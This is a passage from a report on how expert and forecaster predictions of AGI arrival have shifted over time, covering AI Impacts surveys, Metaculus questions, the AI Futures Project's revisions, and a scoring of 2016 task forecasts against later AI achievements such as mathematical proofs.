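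The LEAP experts' overall median of about 2057 is ten years later than the 2023 ESPAI median for HLMI, even though they answered in 2026 and didn't have to consider physical work. This is weak evidence that experts have moved their dates later again, because the LEAP panel includes economists and policy researchers, who may expect slower progress than people who publish machine learning papers. The LEAP question also prompts respondents to set aside some probability for AGI not arriving this century before they think about dates. ESPAI's gamma curves always rise to 100% eventually, and its respondents have to say so explicitly if they think HLMI will never arrive.

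The panel has one direct measure of changing opinion, although it concerns the effects of AI and not the date of AGI. In the summer of 2025 and again in this wave, members estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, on which credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most participants (74%) stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than a level and 11% moved down by more than a level. Because the same people answered the same question both times, a change in who took part can't explain the rise.

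## Why did forecasts move earlier after large language models?

Between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, AI researchers' median date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. Forecasters on Metaculus moved their dates further and started sooner. Several changes over the same period could explain these shifts. Language models improved quickly, ChatGPT made them famous, well-known researchers signed public letters warning about AI, and AI Impacts began inviting people from more publication venues to its survey. Some forecasters also came to believe that making models larger would keep making them more capable. These explanations imply different patterns in the data, so they can be tested at least roughly.

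### The change in the survey's sample

The 2022 survey covered only authors from the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. If the four venues that AI Impacts added in 2023 had caused the shift, their authors should have given much earlier dates.

Where respondents had published does not appear to explain the earlier forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace and colleagues split the 2023 respondents into those who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and those who had not, and the two groups' dates for HLMI differed by three months. The gap was 6.3 years for full automation of labor and 4.5 years for beating professional testers at every Atari game, but less than seven months for nearly everything else.

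About 42% of the people who opened the 2023 survey came only from the added venues. Including them could therefore account for about $0.42 \times 0.25$ years, or roughly five weeks, of the thirteen-year shift in the HLMI date. The same calculation for full automation of labor gives 2.6 years of the 48-year shift.

The surveys also differed in two smaller ways. Only 73% of respondents finished the 2022 survey, against 95% in 2023, so people who lost patience with the questions may have had less influence on the 2022 results. In 2022 the team replaced answers of "never" with the latest year anyone else had given, and in 2023 it replaced them with 100 million years. That change could only have made the 2023 dates later, so it can't explain why they came out earlier.

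### Which milestones moved

If progress in AI changed researchers' minds, dates should have moved most for tasks that language models had become better at. Grace and colleagues compared the two surveys' forecasts for each milestone, using the respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities. The table lists the specific tasks and jobs for which the predicted wait until a 50% chance that AI could do them fell by a statistically significant amount.

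| Milestone | Fall in expected wait (years) | $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| The job each respondent named as among the last to go | 31.7 | 0.026 |
| AI researcher | 21.8 | 0.007 |
| Write a novel or story good enough for the bestseller list | 6.1 | 0.004 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 | 0.041 |
| Give good answers to factual questions that experts have not settled | 5.0 | 0.026 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 3.5 | 0.036 |
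| Retail salesperson | 3.5 | 0.006 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy room | 2.7 | 0.012 |
| Translate speech in a new language, learning from subtitled films | 2.7 | 0.007 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions using the web | 2.3 | 0.040 |
| Turn a short video into a realistic one from another angle | 1.9 | 0.037 |

These figures are waits, and the surveys were about 1.2 years apart. A respondent who still predicted the same date would have given a wait about 1.2 years shorter in the second survey. After allowing for this, the predicted date in the bottom row moved earlier by less than a year.

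Five of the seven tasks in the table involve speech or written language, compared with only about a dozen of all 32 shared tasks. The expected waits for proving publishable theorems, winning at StarCraft and assembling LEGO stayed about the same or grew slightly. The wait for a program that works out the physical laws of a simulated world grew by 3.5 years, which was just short of statistical significance. A general rise in optimism would probably have shortened these waits too. The evidence is only suggestive, because one or two of 32 tests would come out significant by chance, and language models don't obviously help robots run.

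Some predicted dates had clearly been too late. According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that follows AI closely, researchers in 2022 expected AI to write simple Python programs around 2027. In 2023 they moved that date to 2025, although models could perhaps already write such programs in 2023. AI Impacts reported that the expected date for AI to write bestselling fiction had moved earlier, to about 2030, and that the date for automating AI researchers had moved a quarter of a century earlier.

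In 2022 and 2023, researchers were no more likely than in 2016 to say that progress in their own area had sped up while they worked in it, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. The share who said so was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. Whatever moved their HLMI forecast from the 2061 date they gave in 2016 probably happened outside their own areas, which fits a breakthrough in language models that most of them did not work on.

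### GPT-3 came too early

OpenAI released GPT-3 in the summer of 2020. It could already write plausible essays, translate, and pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. By the time AI Impacts opened its next survey in June 2022, Google had also announced PaLM, a much larger language model, and OpenAI had shown DALL-E 2, which draws pictures from written descriptions. Yet the survey's median date for HLMI was only one year earlier than in 2016, so the existence of capable language models was evidently not enough to move it much.

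Before the 2023 survey, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was free to use, in November 2022 and GPT-4, a far more capable model, in March 2023. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, while the model behind the original ChatGPT had scored around the bottom tenth. Researchers may have changed their minds because they had now used a language model themselves, or because GPT-4 was better than they had thought possible. AI Impacts did not survey anyone between the two releases, so its data can't separate these explanations. Metaculus updates its forecasts continuously, so its data offer a better chance of separating them.

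### What moved the Metaculus forecasts

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI, usually called weak and strong. The weak one is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Anthony, 2020), and the strong one is *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Barnett, 2020). Each question has four conditions, and a single system must meet all of them and be able to explain what it is doing.

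| | Weak AGI | Strong AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test at the level of the Loebner Prize's silver award | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, against judges trying to catch it out |
| Knowledge and language | Score 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, which take common sense | Average 90% on a broad set of academic and professional exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject |
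| Mathematics or programming | Beat three quarters of students on the SAT mathematics paper, working from images of the pages | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from its instructions |

80,000 Hours considers the strong definition too strict because it requires robotics, which lags behind the rest of AI, but also too lenient because a system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs. None of the conditions tests long projects or original scientific ideas. Two of them are written tests of the kind language models were rapidly mastering, so better language models brought the forecast date closer almost by definition.

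The history below combines later copies of Metaculus pages with dates that other people recorded at the time. The sources for those dates include a blog post, *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022); Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023); The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*; and Longterm Wiki.

| Date of forecast | Weak AGI | Strong AGI |
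|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 2047 | |
| March 2022 | | Mid-2057 |
| April 2022 | 2033 | |
| July 2022 | | June 2036 |
| September 2022 | | July 2043 |
| December 2022 | October 2027 | |
| January 2023 | | 2039 |
| March 2023 | A little over two years away | October 2031 |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | August to October 2027 | June to October 2033 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
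| Between May and October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| After 10 November 2026 | | April 2030 |

The largest drop came in the spring of 2022, when the strong date moved about twenty-one years earlier in roughly four months. ChatGPT had not been released yet, so it can't have caused the drop. Over those months Google announced PaLM, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, and DeepMind published Chinchilla, a language model that outperformed much larger ones because it was trained on more text. DeepMind's Gato followed in May. These announcements reached people who follow AI research closely, as many Metaculus forecasters do.

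A commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* placed the turning point in the forecasts in December 2021, before any of these releases, and could not think of anything that month that would explain it. But the forecast date for strong AGI was still mid-2057 in March 2022, so most of its fall must have come later.

Newcomers may also have contributed to the shift. Around the time of the April fall, the number of people forecasting weak AGI rose from 284 to 354 in a month. If all 70 newcomers gave earlier dates than everyone already there, and the published date was a simple median, the new median would be the date at the 38th percentile of the original group. That could easily be a few years earlier than the original median without anyone having changed their mind. Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts, so the real effect could have been larger. 80,000 Hours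 reports that Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters with a particular interest in AI, also gave considerably earlier dates in 2023 than in 2022. Newcomers are less likely to explain a change in a team's forecasts than in those of an open website.

The strong date fell again, by about seven years, between January and March 2023. GPT-4 came out in mid-March, when ChatGPT was already several months old. Between September 2022 and January 2023, the period that includes ChatGPT's release, the date fell by about four years, which only partly reversed a rise over the summer. This suggests that new capabilities mattered more to these forecasters than ChatGPT's fame did, though it's hard to be sure with readings this far apart.

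Since then, the forecasts have not moved steadily in one direction. The strong date moved later by more than three years during 2025, but by the end of 2026 it had returned to April 2030, almost the same as in February 2025. The weak date was 2027 in December 2022 and still 2027 in 2026, when a quarter of the probability was after November 2029.

### ChatGPT and the public letters

Two open letters appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with the risks from pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading researchers signed one or both.

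In Grace and colleagues' data, researchers' estimates of the danger from HLMI fell or stayed the same between 2022 and 2023. These estimates should have risen most if the letters had swayed researchers, because the letters were about danger. The average probability that HLMI would have extremely bad results, such as human extinction, fell from 14% to 9%. The share of researchers who gave such results at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the median stayed at 5%. The median answers about whether HLMI would set off an intelligence explosion also stayed the same.

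This is fairly good evidence against the idea that researchers simply absorbed the alarm of 2023. But some may still have become more willing to give dates they already half believed, because after ChatGPT, saying that human-level AI might come within twenty years no longer sounded eccentric. No survey has tested for this.

### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the neural network research behind modern AI, both publicly shortened their estimates in 2023. Hinton, who left Google that May to speak freely about AI's risks, told the *New York Times* that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer believed this. Soon afterwards he gave a new estimate of 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

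He explained why to *MIT Technology Review*. For decades he had assumed that artificial networks would improve as researchers made them more like the brain, but he now thought they might already learn better than the brain does. He said that large language models had at most a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in the brain, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. Thousands of identical copies of a digital model can also each learn something different and share it by exchanging the values of their connections. Brains cannot do this, so people have to teach one another slowly through language.

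The comparison of connections is the weaker part of this argument. GPT-4 had read far more text than anyone could in a lifetime, so its breadth of knowledge may come from how much it read rather than from a better way of learning. Hinton's argument about copying is more solid, but it is mainly about how far machines could overtake people once they caught up, and less about when they would catch up.

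Bengio signed the March letter, and wrote that he probably would not have done so a year earlier. He had been surprised by how soon AI systems could converse well enough to pass for a person. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that he and others had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now thought it could come within a few years or a couple of decades. Like the surveyed researchers, he changed his forecast because a capability arrived earlier than expected. Neither he nor Hinton calculated his new range.

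### Scaling, and the researchers who doubt it

Hinton and Bengio reacted to particular systems. Other forecasters adopted a general rule. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as its makers spend more computation on training:

$$L(C) \approx a\,C^{-b}$$

$L$ is the error, $C$ is the computation, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that researchers fit to the data. They estimated $b$ at about 0.05, which means that ten times the computation reduces the error by about 11%. The Chinchilla paper later showed that developers had been using too little text for the size of their models, so they could get better results from the same computation.

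A forecaster who trusts this relationship can turn a forecast of spending into a forecast of progress, much as Moravec did with the price of computers. Such a forecaster would also see GPT-3 as part of a trend and expect better models as soon as someone pays for them, while someone who expects progress to depend on rare insights would see a single impressive result. This difference could explain why Metaculus forecasters responded to Chinchilla and PaLM in 2022 while the typical researcher did not. The method is still limited, because nobody can predict from a model's error which tasks it will be able to do.

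Many researchers doubt that scaling is enough. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents, most of them academics, thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long argued that systems trained mainly on text don't understand the physical world and can't plan properly, and that AI will need a different design.

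The AAAI result is consistent with the earlier dates in the AI Impacts surveys. Someone can think scaling alone will fail and still expect HLMI by 2047, because two decades leave time for new ideas and far more people and money are now devoted to finding them. But the result suggests that belief in scaling was not the main reason the typical researcher's forecast moved. It also depends on what counts as a "current approach". Developers have since relied heavily on training models through trial and error and letting them reason for longer before answering, and a respondent could reasonably count these either as more scaling or as something new.

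Other dissenters doubt the people who give the earliest dates. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* noted that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had predicted something much like AGI within two to three years, and twenty months later still said two to three years. The commenter preferred surveys, citing a median of 2116 from AI researchers and 2081 from superforecasters. The point about Amodei is fair, but 2116 is the researchers' date for automating every occupation, and they gave 2047 for machines that can do every task.

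The more careful recent forecasts still disagree by decades. The LEAP experts' median in spring 2026 was 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. In October 2026 the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted "AGI 2027". *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) points out that Benaich's prediction doesn't define AGI, while LEAP's specifies which tasks a system must do, how well and at what cost. Some of the gap between the two dates may therefore come from different meanings of "AGI".

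In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress. He found that superforecasters, AI experts and he himself had all expected too little. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. This supports moving dates earlier, although accuracy over eighteen months does not guarantee accuracy over twenty years.

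### Should forecasters expect to revise?

If forecasts have moved earlier for years, it is tempting to assume they will keep doing so. A rational forecaster can't reason this way about their own forecast. Let $A$ be the arrival of human-level AI by 2040, and $E$ a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up next year, such as a very impressive new model. Then

$$P(A) = P(E)\,P(A \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(A \mid \text{not } E)$$

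Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of such a model. If it appears, they will raise their probability of human-level AI by 2040 to 61%, and if it doesn't, they will lower it to 31%. Today's probability must then be $0.3 \times 61\% + 0.7 \times 31\% = 40\%$. The possible rise of 21 points is larger than the possible fall of 9 but less likely, and the expected change is zero. If the forecaster expected to be at 50% next year on average, they should already be at 50% today.

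The average revision is zero, but its likely direction need not be. *Mantic Monday 6/14/22*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, credits Gregory Lewis with pointing out that "rational predictions often update predictably", and its writer admits to having got this wrong. Take a forecaster who gives human-level AI a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year, so that the average wait is about 29.4 years. There is a 96.6% chance that nothing will happen next year, in which case the expected date moves one year later. There is a 3.4% chance that human-level AI will arrive, in which case the date jumps 28.4 years earlier. The average change is

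$$0.966 \times 1 - 0.034 \times 28.4 \approx 0$$

In most years, then, a sensible forecaster with no other evidence should move slightly later.

A long series of revisions in the same direction is a better reason to suspect bad forecasting than a single large revision, which one surprise can explain. It can mean that forecasters take in evidence too slowly, but it can also result from several surprises in the same direction or from a change in who is forecasting. The AI Impacts surveys show some sign of slow updating, since part of the thirteen-year shift would probably have appeared in the summer of 2022 if researchers had taken full account of GPT-3 and PaLM by then. But the surveys contain only two changes in the HLMI median, one of them a single year, which is far too few to establish a pattern.

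Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) asked people to predict the AGI date that leading forecasters would give two years later. The median prediction was May 2035, with a 25% chance of a date before May 2031. The leading forecasters' date turned out to be June 2030. People had underestimated how far the date would move, but even a well-calibrated group would see a date before May 2031 a quarter of the time.

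Extrapolating the revisions themselves soon produces absurd dates. In March 2023, another commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* fitted a line to the changes since the start of 2022 and found that the predicted date was moving sixteen years earlier every year, which would put the arrival of AGI on 31 October 2023.

### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, revises its forecasts in public and gives its reasons. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. By the end of 2025 its members had moved their dates later. Their new model's forecast for full automation of coding was roughly three years later than the old model's, mainly because they assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

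In 2026 the forecasts moved earlier three times. Their main milestone was the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
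| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explained the April revision mostly through "time horizons". METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for the software tasks the model can complete. New models had kept to a fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

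At a constant doubling rate, going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year (about 2,000 hours) requires eleven doublings, which would take about five years at the old rate and a little under four at the new one. Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes another 1.6 doublings, or about six months. The faster rate came largely from new measurements, but the requirement was lowered because of a new judgement about what the measurements meant.

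By August the group had added another method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give a simple version in which the speed-up beyond normal human pace doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working twice as fast with AI, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to working twenty times as fast. The wait is then

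$$5 \times \log_2\left(\frac{20-1}{2-1}\right) \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

which gives May 2028. Two of the three inputs are hard to pin down. Anthropic's employees reported working about four times as fast, while a METR study found a gain of only 4% to 20%, which METR itself thought too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. The authors also differed greatly about the chance of a long delay. Kokotajlo put 90% of his probability before April 2030, while Lifland's 90% point was October 2070.

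The largest change came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. A company using only such AI researchers would do better than one with the best human team and no AI. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had previously given a 50% chance of reaching this level before 2029.

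The group has moved its forecasts in both directions, as the zero-expected-revision argument requires. In 2025 it moved its dates later because it lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before full automation. It then moved them earlier because of a new estimate of the same speed-up. The November revision still depends heavily on that one uncertain estimate. METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and at the low end AI would contribute a factor of only about 1.2.

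## How accurate were researchers' forecasts of specific AI tasks?

Besides HLMI, respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey forecast 32 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to winning the World Series of Poker. Many of these task forecasts can now be checked. They are the best available test of the people who gave the HLMI dates, because the same pool of researchers answered both sets of questions in the same weeks and format. Most of the famous futurists attached no probabilities to their predictions, and the date has passed for only one point on the HLMI curve. Grace and colleagues expected the tasks to provide "ground-truth evidence" about the experts' reliability within a decade.

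This test is limited because each task went to a random subset of respondents, sometimes as few as 24 people, and the published scoring uses the median answer, which measures the group's accuracy rather than any one researcher's. The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* also covered both specific tasks and human-level AI, but it started three years later, so fewer of its forecast dates have passed.

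### Levermore's scoring

Levermore judged all 32 tasks in February 2023. He used only the fixed-probabilities answers, because the fixed-years questions asked about dates at least ten years away.

The survey called a task "feasible" when one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. A task that a system had done by February 2023 had presumably been feasible by February 2022, about 5.5 years after the survey. Levermore therefore compared what had happened by February 2023 with the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey.

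No researcher had given a probability for exactly 5.5 years, so Levermore rounded down to the nearest probability they had given. For writing simple Python code, the median answers were a 10% chance within 3 years and 50% within 10. A straight line between those points gives about 24% at 5.5 years, but Levermore counted the forecast as 10%. He rounded probabilities below 10% up to 10%.

| Forecast chance at 5.5 years | Tasks | Achieved by February 2023 |
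|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

Ten tasks had happened, and Levermore estimated that the forecasts implied about nine. The Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.21. The table is enough to reproduce it. Of the 24 tasks counted at 10%, six happened and 18 did not, seven tasks counted at 50%, and poker counted at 90%:

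$$\frac{(6 \times 0.81 + 18 \times 0.01) + 7 \times 0.25 + 0.01}{32} \approx 0.21$$

Levermore concluded that the researchers did "a fairly good job". That is a fair description of their forecast for the total number of successes, but it overstates how well they predicted which tasks would succeed. Someone who expected nine successes but had no idea which tasks they would be could have given every task a 28% chance and scored 0.216, only slightly worse than the researchers' unrounded score of 0.2125.

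He also scored altered versions of the forecasts. The right-hand column below shows the same calculation using straight lines between the three points instead of rounding.

| Version of the forecasts | Levermore's score | Score without rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Every wait 1.5 times longer | 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both) | 0.23 |
| As given | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 | 0.25 |
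| Dates shuffled among the tasks | 0.31 | |

The real forecasts score best either way, which suggests that the researchers were not badly wrong about the overall pace. But rounding exaggerates their lead. Thirteen tasks had a 10% point at exactly five years, just inside the cutoff, so even slightly longer waits push all thirteen past it. Without rounding, forecasts with waits 50% longer would have scored almost as well.

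The shuffled version tests whether the researchers knew which tasks would come sooner. Levermore's 0.31 came from a single random shuffle that scored worse than the average of about 0.27 across all possible shuffles. Roughly one shuffle in nine scores at least as well as the real forecasts, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the researchers could rank the tasks.

Researchers gave the same median forecast for thirteen different tasks, a 10% chance that AI would manage them within five years and a 50% chance within ten. These tasks included imitating a Taylor Swift song, assembling any LEGO set and outrunning the fastest people over five kilometres. Five and ten years look like the answers people give when they have no particular view.

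### How much depends on the judge

Levermore calls his verdicts somewhat subjective, and gave a 90% chance that the true number of achieved tasks was between 7 and 15. He judged that AI could not yet write a high school history essay that would get high marks, although ChatGPT had been out for three months. Counting the essay as achieved would worsen the researchers' score to 0.24, because his rounding had reduced their forecast for it to 10%. One more change of that kind would take it above 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time.

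Levermore counted the Python task as achieved, but another judge might not. Grace and colleagues had specified that the system would be given only a description of what counts as a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. The language models that could write sorting code by 2023 had trained on huge amounts of public code, including many sorting programs, so a judge who thinks "given" covers training data would not count the task as achieved.

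It is also hard to tell whether a task is feasible when no AI has done it, because it may be too hard or labs may not have made the effort. Researchers gave AI a 90% chance of beating the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds within six years, and Levermore found no system that had. The game has simple controls and a clear score, so it suits existing training methods, but a large lab has little reason to spend a year on it. Levermore also counted only public achievements, and labs may have done some of the tasks without announcing it, so his total is probably too low.

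Judges can disagree even about a well-publicised result. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari benchmark. The survey question was about beating professional testers on *all* Atari games, of which there are hundreds, and Levermore marked the task as not achieved.

### After ten years

The forecasts were ten years old by the middle of 2026. They implied that about 18 of the 32 tasks in Levermore's table would be achieved by then, based on the sum of each task's chance at ten years. Although 28 of the tasks have medians of ten years or less, 15 of those medians are exactly ten years, so each of those 15 tasks had only an even chance.

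As with HLMI, the fixed-years framing produced later dates for many tasks. People who gave years put the 50% point for a Top 40 song ten years away, while those asked for the probability within ten years gave a median of 27.5%. When Grace and colleagues combined the two versions, 20 tasks had at least an even chance within ten years, instead of 28.

The table below reconsiders nine tasks that Levermore marked as not achieved, chosen to cover writing, mathematics, games and physical work.

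| Task | 50% date in 2016 | December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a high school history essay that gets high marks | 2023 | Done | GPT-4 got the top grade on a US history exam for advanced high school students, which includes essays |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | Done | A DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | Mostly done | Proofs of famous open problems in 2026 |
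| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 2026 | Done | A robot ran a half marathon faster than the human record |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | Arguable | Agent57's results on 57 games |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2021 | Not shown | Robots can fold, but slowly |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2026 | Not shown | No known demonstration on arbitrary sets |
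| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2021 | Not shown | DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but not the very best |
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 2020 | Not shown | No large lab seems to have made a serious attempt |

The 2016 median forecast for the five-kilometre race was ten years, which was almost exactly right, although it would have looked much too optimistic for nine of those years. At the Beijing half marathon in April 2025, the fastest robot took two hours and forty minutes. A year later, a robot from the Chinese company Honor finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. At that pace, five kilometres takes just under twelve minutes, which is faster than anyone has ever run the distance.

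Folding laundry is the clearest case of a physical task that robots have not mastered by the forecast date. Several companies have shown robots folding clothes, so the robots mainly lack speed. In 2025 the start-up Dyna Robotics reported that its robot had folded napkins for 24 hours at about 60% of human speed, and napkins are much easier to fold than shirts. Even if a robot matched shop employees now, it would be about five years later than the median forecast.

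Adding the essay, the Putnam and the race to Levermore's ten brings the number of achieved tasks to 13. The theorems and the Atari games could raise it to 15. The table omits another 13 tasks that he marked as not achieved. Current models may well be able to do some of these, such as translating as well as an untrained bilingual person or handling telephone banking, but confirming that would take a careful comparison with people. Under Levermore's one-year rule, a task first done by a system in mid-2027 will also count as feasible by mid-2026. The final total could therefore easily reach the 18 or so that the forecasts implied.

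### The mathematics forecasts

Some individual forecasts were wrong by decades even though the total was about right. The largest of these errors were in mathematics.

The Putnam is an annual math contest for North American university students in which a typical entrant solves almost nothing. In 2016 researchers gave AI a 10% chance of matching the best entrants by 2031. In November 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that its model scored 118 on a Putnam exam where the best human score was 90. The later surveys added a harder task, solving a long-standing open problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000.

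| Survey | Task | Median date | When AI did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 2025 |
| 2016 | Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | Mostly by 2026 |
| 2023 | Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2045 | 2026 |
| 2023 | Solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | 2050 | September 2026 |
| December 2024 | Solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |

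The 2016 dates come from Levermore's table. Combining the answers to both versions of the question gives slightly earlier dates, 2050 for the Putnam and 2059 for the theorems, but barely improves the forecasts' accuracy. The median forecast from the December 2024 survey, as reported by Todd, was about four years later than the 2023 median. AI solved such a problem less than two years after the 2024 survey.

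On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof about the equations that describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. The proof shows that it can, because a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can develop a "singularity", a point where the equations stop making sense. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians found the proof, and that a computer checked it in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs.

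The result surprised even the people who started the search. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI had set its model to work on all six remaining Millennium problems a week earlier. The researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any." The agents worked for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages, at a cost of millions of dollars. The cost doesn't matter for the survey, which asked only what a well-resourced lab could do.

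Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced, "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof" (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians ran several proof-checking programs on it the next day and expressed "full confidence" that it is correct, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

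These results meet the Millennium milestone, but the 2016 theorem task is harder to judge. It requires AI to come up with publishable theorems and prove them "routinely and autonomously". Todd writes that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October 2026, which seems to count as routine. Autonomy is less certain, because people had posed the famous problems and Alpöge described the Riemann proof as joint work with Claude.

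The independence of the Navier–Stokes proof is also disputed. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent nearly a year on closely related problems with the help of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before its release, but, according to The Pioneer, it could not rule out that anonymised data from their sessions had helped to improve its models. This does not affect whether the proofs are correct, but a strict judge could still say that AI has not shown it can do the whole 2016 task alone.

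The size of these misses in years makes them look worse than they were as probability forecasts. The theorem task had a 10% chance by 2026, so the 2016 respondents had allowed for something like this. In a list of 32 tasks, about three should arrive before their 10% dates even if the forecasters are perfectly calibrated. For the Millennium problem, the median wait in 2023 was 27 years. If the chance was the same every year, the forecast gave about 7% to a solution within the three years that it took:

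$$1 - 0.5^{2.9/27} \approx 0.07$$

The same calculation for the December 2024 forecast gives about 4%. One such surprise would be weak evidence against the forecasters, but separate surveys over eight years all gave dates for the mathematics that were much too late.

Other forecasters did only somewhat better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. That is earlier than the survey dates, but "substantially help" is an easier standard. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that require new ideas. The 2016 respondents expected the same kind of gap, with fifteen years between the Putnam and publishable theorems, but it turned out to be about one year.

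### General bias or uneven progress?

Researchers' forecasts were not too late in every field, which suggests that they weren't simply too cautious about AI. The table groups the 32 tasks by field, using Levermore's verdicts from February 2023 and unrounded forecast probabilities.

| Field | Tasks | Successes the forecasts implied | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, speech and code | 13 | 3.0 | 6 |
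| Games | 7 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Robotics | 3 | 0.8 | 0 |
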